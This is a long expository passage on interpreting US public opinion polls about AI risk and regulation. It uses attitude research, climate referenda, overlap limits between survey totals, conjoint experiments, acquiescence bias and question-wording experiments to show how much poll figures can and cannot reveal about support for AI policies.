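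The best-known test of the principle is Davidson and Jaccard's *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (1979). They interviewed a random sample of 244 married women in a Midwestern city in three rounds over two years, and compared several attitudes with whether the women used the contraceptive pill. The correlation with use was 0.08 for attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using the pill, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it within the next two years.

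Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so general attitudes accounted for less than 1% of the variation in pill use and the most specific ones for about 32%. Nearly all of the improvement came from naming the target and the action, and the time limit added little. The low figure for general attitudes makes sense, since a woman could favour birth control but use another method or be hoping for a child.

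Even the best measure left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Predictions were also less accurate when two years rather than one passed between the question and the act, and when the outcome depended on events outside the woman's control. Both problems apply to a voter's intention to support an AI bill, because the vote may be years away and the bill may never reach a ballot.

*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) cites similar evidence from an analysis that pooled eight studies that varied only how specific the attitude was. Attitudes to a single behaviour had an average correlation of 0.54 with that behaviour, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes.

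General attitudes can still predict a person's overall pattern of behavior. In one study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, people reported which of 100 religious acts they performed. Their general attitudes to religion predicted most of the individual acts poorly but had correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 with the total. Concern about AI may similarly predict someone's position on one licensing bill poorly but their overall response to dozens of AI bills, petitions and candidates fairly well.

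Most of this research concerns private behaviour, such as taking a pill, which is different from supporting a policy, so the 0.08 shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI.

Popular principles also make poor predictors for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose 95% of people agree that companies should test AI for safety and 50% support the testing rule. Even if every supporter of the rule agrees with the principle, the correlation between the two answers can't be higher than about 0.23, because almost all the rule's opponents agree with the principle too. If 59% agreed with the principle, as they did with the CAIS statement, the maximum would be about 0.83. A statement that divides people can therefore, at least in theory, be a better predictor of their views on policy than one that nearly everyone accepts.

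### Answers without settled opinions

The argument so far assumes that people have an opinion on the specific policy. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many don't. He used a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

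Converse explained the pattern by dividing people into a group whose opinions never changed and a group who answered at random. If a share *s* belongs to the first group, *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of the population will give the same answer twice. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so only about 30% would have a settled opinion. On one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and Converse put the group with settled opinions at under 20% of the electorate. Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes.

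Converse argued that the changes in people's answers were random. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but generally they didn't. The model fitted the other questions less well, and for those Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blamed the questions instead. A single question measures an opinion with a lot of error, because people misread it or hesitate between two answers. When they averaged the answers to many questions on the same broad issue, such as government involvement in the economy, the errors largely cancelled out. The averages were much more stable over time, in some cases nearly as stable as party loyalty, and predicted presidential votes much better.

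Averaging answers can greatly reduce error. Suppose 40% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences of opinion and the rest is error. If ten such questions measure the same opinion and their errors are independent, the standard formula gives 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 87%, as the share of variation in their average that reflects real differences.

This reply is convincing for broad leanings, but it only partly answers Converse on particular policies. An average of ten questions about AI regulation would show whether a person leans towards stricter rules, but not whether they have a settled view on a 90-day wait, which is what legislators have to vote on. Few people have ever had to think about a federal testing agency for AI models, so a single question about one probably records many opinions formed on the spot. Such answers still show how people react to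 a first description, but an opposing campaign could change them quickly.

### Climate policy

Climate change is the closest precedent for AI risk. The danger is global and partly in the future, many people say it worries them, and any one government can doubt that acting alone would help. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries for *Fighting Climate Change* (2022). They found that support for a climate measure depended mainly on people's beliefs about whether it would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether their own household would lose.

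Beliefs like these don't prove much on their own, because people who already like a policy tend to think well of its effects. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment. Explaining how the policies work and who would benefit raised support substantially in many countries, while information about climate damage alone did little. If AI is similar, persuading more people that the risk is serious won't by itself win many supporters for a testing rule. People would also have to believe that the tests catch dangerous models.

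Washington State voted twice on whether to put a price on carbon emissions. The first vote, in 2016, was on Initiative 732, a carbon dioxide tax that would have started at $15 a ton and then risen. The initiative would have returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax, support for low-income workers and tax cuts for manufacturers. Some environmental and labour groups refused to back it, partly because they wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and the communities most affected. It lost, with about 41% in favour.

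In 2018 Initiative 1631 addressed that objection. It proposed a fee, again starting at $15 a ton, and reserved most of the money for clean energy and related projects. Yale University estimated that a majority of the state's adults were worried about global warming, and in an October poll about half of voters were in favour of the initiative and just over a third against. Opponents, mostly oil companies, spent more than $30 million. The initiative won about 43% of the vote.

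Undecided voters can't fully explain that result, because support would still have been about half if all of them had voted no. Unless the poll was wrong, some supporters must have changed their minds or stayed at home. A poll of 400 people, a common size for a single state, has a margin of error of about five points, so chance could account for much of the difference. Two initiatives in one state can't separate the effects of cost, campaign spending and design, but they show that voters who are worried about a problem can twice reject measures meant to address it.

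In a third vote, however, Washington voters kept a different carbon-pricing system, which makes large polluters buy permits. The legislature had adopted it in 2021, and about 62% of voters rejected a 2024 initiative to repeal it. In all three votes, the majority chose to leave the law as it was. A referendum on an AI rule might likewise depend on whether the rule already exists when people vote.

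The comparison with AI is weakest on household costs. Burning a gallon of petrol releases nearly 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon tax of $15 a ton adds about 13 cents a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would pay about $67 more and see the increase at every visit to the pump. If an AI developer with 100 million users pays $20 million a year for a licence and passes on the whole cost, each user pays 20 cents a year. Most AI safety rules also put their direct costs on a few companies, so one of the main objections to a carbon tax doesn't apply to them.

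Opponents of an AI rule would have to campaign on less visible losses, such as a slower arrival of new medicines or an advantage for China. Voters can't check these against a bill or a receipt, so they are easier to dismiss but also to exaggerate. A long pause in AI development would be more like the carbon tax, since it could affect people's jobs and savings.

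## Checking whether the people who are worried also back the policy

In 2018 most adults in Washington State were worried about global warming, and most voters rejected a proposed carbon fee. These two results don't show how worried people voted. All of the 43% who voted yes may have been worried, in which case most worried voters probably backed the fee but were outvoted. Finding out would require both answers from the same people. Polls on AI raise the same problem when they report separately that most people are concerned and that most support a policy.

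### How far two majorities can overlap

Two totals limit how many people can hold both views, but they don't show the exact number. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 59 agree with a general statement and 51 back a policy. That makes 110 positive answers, so at least 10 people must have given two. At most 51 can have done so, because only 51 back the policy. In general, if *a*% hold one view and *b*% hold the other, the share who hold both is at least (*a* + *b* − 100)%, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *a*% and *b*%.

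The 59 and the 51 match two real survey results. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the CAIS statement in June 2023, and its April survey estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research. Between 10% and 51% of adults could therefore have held both views. Different people answered the two surveys, seven weeks apart, so this range only illustrates the method. The table shows three populations that would all give the same two percentages.

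| | Smallest overlap | No relationship | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and back the pause | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| Agree only | 49% | 29% | 8% |
| Back the pause only | 41% | 21% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% | 41% |
| Support for the pause among those who agree | 17% | 51% | 86% |
| Support for the pause among everyone else | 100% | 51% | 0% |

If the people who call AI risk a priority and the people who back a pause overlap as little as possible, most people who call AI risk a priority don't back a pause, and everyone else does. If the two groups overlap as much as possible, everyone who backs a pause also calls AI risk a priority.

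When the two shares add up to more than 100%, the distance between the limits is 100 minus the larger share, or 41 points here. The limits are therefore most informative when nearly everyone holds one of the views. If 95% of people backed a testing rule, the overlap with the 59% would be between 54% and 59%. Sampling error widens the range between the limits, because an error of two points in each share can move the lower limit by four points.

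Doing the calculation with opponents instead of supporters can also help. In April 2023, 25% of adults opposed the pause, and the rest of those who didn't support it were neutral or didn't know. If the two polls had covered the same people, at most 25% could have both agreed with the statement and opposed the pause, so at least 34% would have agreed without opposing it. That 34% is a better guide to likely resistance than the 10%.

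### Counting both answers at once

A pollster who has asked the same people both questions can replace the limits with a single figure by using a cross-tabulation, a table that counts respondents by their answers to two questions at once. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports such a figure, although it concerns priority instead of policy. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. From those totals alone, the share of voters who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two could have been anywhere from 21% to 27%, and the cross-tabulation showed that it was 25%.

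About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. They make up roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, but a third of those who ranked AI in their top two. Both shares describe the same people, so readers need to check which group each share is based on.

The figure for people who aren't worried matters too. Among voters who didn't think extinction likely, about 5% ranked AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to rank AI that high, although rounding could hide a difference of a few points. Similarly, a poll finding that 70% of worried people back the testing rule would suggest a link with worry only if support were lower among people who aren't worried.

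These comparisons need large samples. In a poll of 1,000 people in which 59% agree with a statement and 26% disagree, the margin of error in measuring each group's support for a policy is about four points for those who agree and six for those who disagree. A difference of less than about seven points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### Early surveys that asked about both

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed the same 2,444 adults about their concerns and about policy. The survey came weeks after an open letter had called for a six-month pause, and before CAIS published its statement, so it records early opinion. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. When asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug approval, 70% said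 yes and 21% said no.

Only 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, so at least 29% must have backed the pause, and at least 48% the agency, without believing this. The survey also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least 18% expected this and still wanted the agency. These limits are firmer than those in the table because every answer came from the same sample.

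Elsey and Moss then used regression, a method that estimates how one answer varies with another among people who are similar in other respects. For example, suppose half of a population is under 50. Among them, 40% worry about AI and 40% back a pause. Among older people, both figures are 80%. Suppose also that within each age group, worried people are no more likely than others to back the pause. In the whole population, 67% of worried people still back it, against 50% of the rest, because most worried people are older. A regression that includes age compares people within the same age group, so the 17-point difference disappears.

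Age can also hide a link between expecting extinction and backing a pause. In the April survey, a smaller share of older adults thought extinction was at all likely, but the oldest group seemed the most supportive of a pause. A comparison that doesn't adjust for age would therefore tend to understate any link.

After adjusting for demographic traits and other attitudes to AI, Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction more likely. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose it. These optimists also tended to oppose the agency, but support for the agency was not robustly linked to worry or to expecting extinction, so the survey is poor evidence that people who feared extinction were more likely than others to support one.

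One possible explanation is that people had so many other reasons to support an agency that fear of extinction added little. Democrats also supported the agency more than Republicans or independents did, while opinions of the pause didn't differ by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without the government.

The adjustment may also have removed part of the link. Suppose someone worries about AI because they expect extinction, and wants an agency because they worry. A regression that compares only people with the same level of worry would miss this effect of expecting extinction.

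The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other minds, asked about much stricter policies in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, each designed to represent US adults. Bullock and colleagues analysed the last wave, which ran from May to July 2023.

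In that wave, 49% thought AI development was too fast, and 48% were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to the Sentience Institute. Every restriction in this list had more support than either of those views:

- government regulation that slows AI development (71%)
- a six-month pause (69%)
- a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans (64%)
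- a ban on developing such AI at all (63%)

At least 22% of adults must have supported regulation that slows AI without thinking that AI was moving too fast. People who weren't sure about the pace, 19% of the sample, could account for most of this group, since someone who can't tell whether AI is moving too fast may still prefer caution. Some respondents probably also agreed with whatever they read. When respondents were asked about opposition, 37% opposed such regulation, which leaves at most 63% in favour. Even if 63% were in favour, at least 14% wanted to slow AI without thinking it was moving too fast.

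The AIMS totals are much less informative about whether concern and support go together. They are compatible with anywhere from 11% to 48% of adults being both concerned about extinction and in favour of banning AI smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues found that the link between trust in government and support for slowing AI shrank once they accounted for perceived risk. This hints that concern and support are related, since the link would be unlikely to shrink if perceived risk had nothing to do with support.

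Two trends, like two totals, may come from different people. Anthis and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2023 people came to feel more threatened by AI and also became more opposed to building "digital minds", AI systems that seem to have faculties such as reasoning or emotion. But each wave of the survey excluded anyone who had taken part before, so it can't show whether the people who came to feel more threatened were the same people who became more opposed to digital minds.

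### Why a correlation doesn't show that concern causes support

Suppose a cross-tabulation shows that 80% of people who agree with the CAIS statement back the 90-day testing rule, compared with 50% of everyone else. Persuading more people to agree with the statement still might not win more support for the rule. The support may have come first, if people who already wanted to restrain technology companies were more willing to believe that AI is dangerous. A general distrust of new technology could also lead people to give both answers. A regression can adjust for distrust only if the pollster measured it, and even then it can't show which opinion came first.

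If agreeing with the statement causes the whole 30-point difference, a campaign that persuades another 10% of the population to agree would add three points to support for the rule. It would add nothing if distrust of technology causes the whole difference.

An experiment like the one in the 20-country study of climate policy can distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would show evidence about AI risk to a random half of the participants, then ask all of them about the testing rule.

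*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured a change in concern, but not in support for a policy. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey included the CAIS sentence and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

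After the talk, agreement with the CAIS sentence rose from 93% to 96%, and the median probability rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the talk, and respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual even before the talk. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

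The survey is most useful because it asked people for their own estimate of the risk as well as whether they agreed with the CAIS sentence. Before the talk, 57% of the group put the probability at 40% or more. Since 93% agreed with the sentence, at least 36% of the group must have called the risk a global priority while putting it below 40%. That is reasonable, because even a 5% chance of extinction could justify a large effort. But someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% would probably accept very different sacrifices to reduce it, and their agreement with the CAIS sentence doesn't distinguish them.

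A high probability wouldn't show support for a policy either. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers apply to a world with little or no regulation. A person who answered 70% might think that mandatory testing would remove most of the danger, or that it would make no difference.

### Varying the policy in an experiment

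All these surveys asked about fixed policies. In their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policy instead. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features with two versions each:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
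- it would apply either nationally or internationally

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A computer assigned the proposals' features at random, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. Over more than 128,000 pairs, these other differences cancel out, so if respondents choose safety proposals more often, the proposals' purpose must be the reason.

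The 12-point preference for safety means that respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These averages understate the preference because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, respondents must have chosen safety about 61% of the time to produce the overall result.

Making a proposal international raised its chances of being chosen by about 3 percentage points. Government control had about the same effect, and the proposal's purpose had about four times as much. Added together, the published effects suggest that a proposal for international safety rules from governments would beat a random alternative about 59% of the time, and one for national innovation rules from technology firms about 41%. These percentages aren't levels of public support. About 39% of respondents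 failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly clearer among those who passed.

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk. Those who saw it mainly as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The two groups differed less on who should develop the rules and at what level. General concern therefore seems to predict what people want regulation to achieve better than it predicts which institution they want in charge. This link with concern is still a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the proposals but not respondents' views of AI.

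Perceived risk was also only weakly correlated (0.11) with agreement that AI requires regulation, accounting for only about 1% of the variation. One reason is that a correlation measures how closely answers follow a straight line, and these didn't. After adjustment for country, demographic traits and other attitudes, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale of agreement than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The least support came from people who saw it as neither. They scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and may not have thought much about AI.

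The experiment also helps interpret the word "global" in the CAIS statement. US respondents preferred safety to innovation by about 17 points, but whether a proposal was national or international changed their choices by less than half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. This fits the nearly even split on international coordination in the Fox News poll of May 2026. Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points, while those in the other five countries preferred international ones. An American who agrees that AI risk should be a global priority may mean that every country should take it seriously, without wanting other countries to help write American rules.

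Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules came mainly from people who already favoured working with other countries to solve global problems, even if their own country lost some sovereignty, and was almost absent among people who didn't. Support for a treaty on AI may therefore depend more on people's views of international cooperation than on how dangerous they think AI is. The subject of the treaty matters too, since international rules had a 5-point advantage for warfare but only about 2 points for policing and the workplace.

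On average, respondents rated even the less popular versions above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The published estimates imply about 4.5 for the least popular combination and 4.8 for the most popular. Many people who prefer one design would therefore probably accept another. But respondents had little reason to object, because each proposal had an attractive purpose and none stated a downside, such as higher prices or slower access to new products. The proposals also didn't mention frontier AI or extinction. Someone could rate every safety proposal a 6 and still oppose a rule that delays new models by 90 days.

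A similar experiment on the testing rule could ask everyone about the CAIS statement, then vary the length of the wait and the number of companies covered. If a longer wait reduced support as much among people who agreed with the statement as among people who disagreed, general concern wouldn't have made people more willing to accept the delay.

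## Testing the question's wording and the alternatives it offers

Polls on AI policy can give very different figures for the same public, depending on how pollsters ask. Anyone relying on a result should check whether respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement or to choose between options, what the alternative was, whether they heard the case against the policy, and who paid for the poll. Most of these details are in the toplines, the pollster's table of full results.

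The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that is good to practise on, because the same people answered many questions about similar policies. The institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It used opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer for surveys, and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points.

### Agreeing with a statement

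The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At most 8% disagreed with each statement.

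For each statement, "agree" was the answer in favour of caution. Some of the agreement may therefore come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People may agree to be polite, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is serious but wants Congress to stay out of it has no accurate answer.

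Pollsters can measure acquiescence by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can show control. Suppose that 82% of one half agree with the original, 28% of the other half agree with the opposite, and nobody is unsure. If everyone answered on the content alone, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, which suggests that about 10% of people would agree with either version. Subtracting them from each figure leaves 72% who want companies to wait and 18% who don't, a ratio of four to one.

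The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contain only one version of each statement, so this calculation isn't possible for its survey. Averages from other experiments, reported by the survey researchers Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), give a rough idea of the likely effect. Across ten studies, on average, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In eight studies, agreement with a statement was on average 14 points higher than the share who chose the same view when the opposing view was also offered. Krosnick and Presser put the overall effect at about 10 points.

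Acquiescence may well have inflated the 82%, but it probably didn't create the majority. Taking 14 points off still leaves 68%, though this correction is rough because the effect varies from question to question. Acquiescence also tends to be more common among people with less education, but in the AI Policy Institute's (2026) breakdowns, graduates were slightly more likely than other voters to agree with the statement about control (85% against 81%).

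A forced choice, which makes respondents pick between two stated options, avoids this problem because there is no statement to agree with. But the result then depends on how the pollster words both options, and it can also depend on their order. When people read questions on a screen, the inattentive tend to pick the first option. The toplines list the option with more oversight second in every pair that compares it with a lighter approach, so if voters saw the options in that order, the order probably didn't increase support for oversight.

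### What respondents could choose instead

The AI Policy Institute also asked the voters it polled to choose between three policies, two at a time. A temporary ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control. The third option was no regulation of AI developers.

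Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, and its advocates and opponents could each truthfully report the figure that suited them.

At least 61% of voters agreed that companies should wait until they can show control but didn't choose the ban over standards, since 82% agreed with the statement and 21% chose the ban. These voters may have been consistent. The statement was about AI smarter than humans, while the ban would stop any system more powerful than today's, including systems that aren't smarter than humans. The statement also didn't mention a law. And mandatory standards were described as preventing AI from evading human control, so a voter who cared about control could reasonably think that standards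 were enough.

The swing from 63% to 21% doesn't require unstable opinions either. The table shows 100 hypothetical voters, each with a fixed order of preference.

| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Ban | No regulation | 55 |
| Ban | Standards | No regulation | 24 |
| Standards | No regulation | Ban | 12 |
| No regulation | Standards | Ban | 9 |

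Among these voters, standards beat no regulation by 91 to 9 and the ban by 76 to 24, and the ban beats no regulation by 79 to 21. These figures match the survey's results, excluding voters who weren't sure. The real voters' preferences may have been less orderly, but the example shows how a policy can win a large majority in one pairing and lose heavily in another. The 55 voters in the first row would accept a ban if the alternative were no rules, but they wouldn't campaign for one while standards were available.

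The alternative offered also affects which groups seem most in favour of a policy. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban. When the alternative was standards, 21% of each did. Graduates and other voters were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation (63% each), but 25% of voters without a degree chose it over standards, compared with 13% of graduates.

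The institute's questions about local data centers follow the same pattern. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to keep new data centers out of their community. That share was 38% when the data center's AI systems had to meet safeguards, with 47% choosing the data center. The ban was worded the same way in both questions, and at least 19% of voters must have stopped choosing it when the alternative changed.

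Their reasons for switching are less clear. The safeguards could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who lose their jobs, so some voters may have cared only about jobs. None of the safeguards would lower an electricity bill or reduce noise, so opponents with those worries had no obvious reason to switch unless they liked the idea of a compromise. The same safeguards might persuade far fewer people at a council meeting where residents discuss water and power.

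#### A middle option

Some polls offer more than two positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and released alongside a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and a further 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled.

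Together, these groups make up the 64% of adults who oppose building it now, but they disagree about the goal. Someone in the 34% may hope for superhuman AI within ten years and want developers to do the safety work first, while someone in the 30% wants them to stop for good. A law that lets a company proceed once it passes a test would suit the first person but might appal the second. The title of the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), combines two policies that voters polled by the AI Policy Institute treated very differently when they had to choose between them.

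Both the 64% and the 82% who agreed that companies should wait until they can show control want proof before anyone builds such AI. The lower figure comes from the survey in which people chose among several positions, as research on acquiescence would predict. But the two surveys also differed in date, population and wording, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure acquiescence.

A forced choice can also hide people who would accept both options. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules. It also found that 54% said the government should create rules for the companies, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. At least 7% must therefore have wanted both, and a forced choice would have counted them on only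 one side.

Offering an alternative made opinion on international cooperation look much more divided. In May, Fox News made voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. They split almost evenly, with six in ten Republicans choosing to act independently. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked whether voters supported or opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 55% were in favour and 26% against (49% and 33% among Republicans). Its question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have raised support. People with mixed feelings also probably found it easier to choose independence in the Fox News poll than to oppose shared standards, which is a more negative answer.

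#### Eight ways to ask about oversight

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. This table lists them in the order they appear in the toplines. The "Against" column shows either opposition to the proposal or support for the alternative.

| Oversight proposal | Alternative | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models | Oppose | 59% | 23% |
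| Formal safety review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before wide release | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Law requiring companies to run safety tests | Oppose | 71% | 13% |

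Two readings fit these results. The first is that support for oversight is stable. At least 59% support it in every version of the question, and it leads by at least five to two. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in the outcome, found a similar majority (68%) for more regulation.

On the second reading, the figure for any one policy depends on the alternatives offered. The 78% came from a question that gave voters almost no reason to choose the alternative. Its description of no regulation mentioned that AI producers would escape responsibility but not that products might be cheaper or arrive sooner. When the alternative was described as helping American companies develop AI quickly, its share rose from 8% to 19%. Government testing had the lowest support, at 59%, but it was also the first question about AI. By the time voters reached the law on safety tests, which 71%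 supported, they had read several times about bioweapons and loss of control.

The survey is good evidence that most voters prefer some federal oversight to little or none, but weak evidence of how much support any particular law would have. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its web summary that the size of the majority depends on the question. But its report describes "the same majority" as preferring binding oversight in all eight versions, when at most 59% can have done so.

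Support also varies with the overseer's powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in June, 89% of US adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. Fewer, 80%, supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. The 80% figure is more relevant to the hypothetical 90-day testing rule, because that rule would hold back untested models.

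### Whether respondents heard the other side

According to the AI Policy Institute's report, its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The toplines don't support this for the three questions that compare standards, a ban and no regulation in pairs. Voters got a description of each option but no objections to it, such as that standards might slow down useful products or that a ban might let China take the lead.

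Other questions in the survey gave both sides. Before judging the law on safety tests, voters read that supporters thought it would prevent large-scale harm and that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Of these voters, 71% supported the law and 13% opposed it. So support can be strong even after people read a short objection, although the survey can't show how many people the objection put off, because nobody answered the question without it.

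Younger voters supported this law much less than the general statements. Among those aged 18 to 34, 77% agreed that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control, but only 46% supported the testing law and 32% opposed it. The survey's overall margin of error implies a margin of about nine points for the 215 people in this group, so the 31-point gap is too large to be chance. Acquiescence, the opposing argument and a dislike of government control could all have contributed to it.

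#### An experiment on the wording

The polling company YouGov (2023) ran a proper test of counterarguments in April 2023. On 3 April, it asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't mention anyone who disagreed. Support was 69%.

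Critics suspected that this introduction had pushed people towards a yes. So between 7 and 11 April, YouGov randomly divided a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens into three groups. The first group got the question without the introduction. The second got the original version, with the introduction. The third got the original version plus a statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

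| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' argument | 61% | 19% |
| Arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that these wordings had little effect, which is a reason not to assume that a one-sided introduction must explain a high figure. But each group had only about 333 people, so a difference of less than about eight points could be due to chance. The experiment rules out a very large effect of these arguments but not a moderate one.

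With the original wording, support for a pause was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a drop larger than any difference between the three versions of the question. The second poll included only citizens, placed the question after a series on human extinction, and took place several days later, when news of the letter was less fresh. Rethink Priorities found 51% support later that month when it tried to replicate YouGov's first poll with different wording and a neutral option. Changes in the sample, the order of questions and the answer options can therefore matter as much as an added argument.

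#### Longer arguments

A sentence from critics may be too short to make anyone reconsider. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gave people much more to consider. The programme surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Participants read a briefing on the benefits and dangers of AI, then considered six proposals, rating arguments for and against most of them before giving a verdict. According to the programme's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate checked that the briefings were balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available.

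The proposal closest to the testing rule would require AI programs to pass tests before companies or agencies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved third party would run the tests. Participants read five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for it convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing.

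The most successful objection was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own political bias into the tests. It was at least somewhat convincing to 69% of participants, yet 79% favoured the proposal at the end. At least 48% must therefore have found the objection at least somewhat convincing and still supported the policy. A poll that asked only about the objection would overstate opposition to the proposal.

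The other five proposals also had large majorities:

- a label on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video (80%)
- a ban on deepfakes in political campaign advertisements (80%)
- government audits of AI programs already in use (78%)
- disclosure of how companies trained their AI, when the government asks (74%)
- an international treaty against weapons that choose to fire without a human decision (74%)

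These figures don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The Program for Public Consultation asked for a verdict only after the arguments, so support might have been higher, lower or the same at the start. To measure a shift, it could have asked a separate random group for a verdict without showing them the arguments. Participants read no new arguments about audits, and support for them was only a point lower than for testing in advance. This hints that the arguments had little effect, but participants had just read ten arguments on a very similar subject, which could also have influenced their views on audits.

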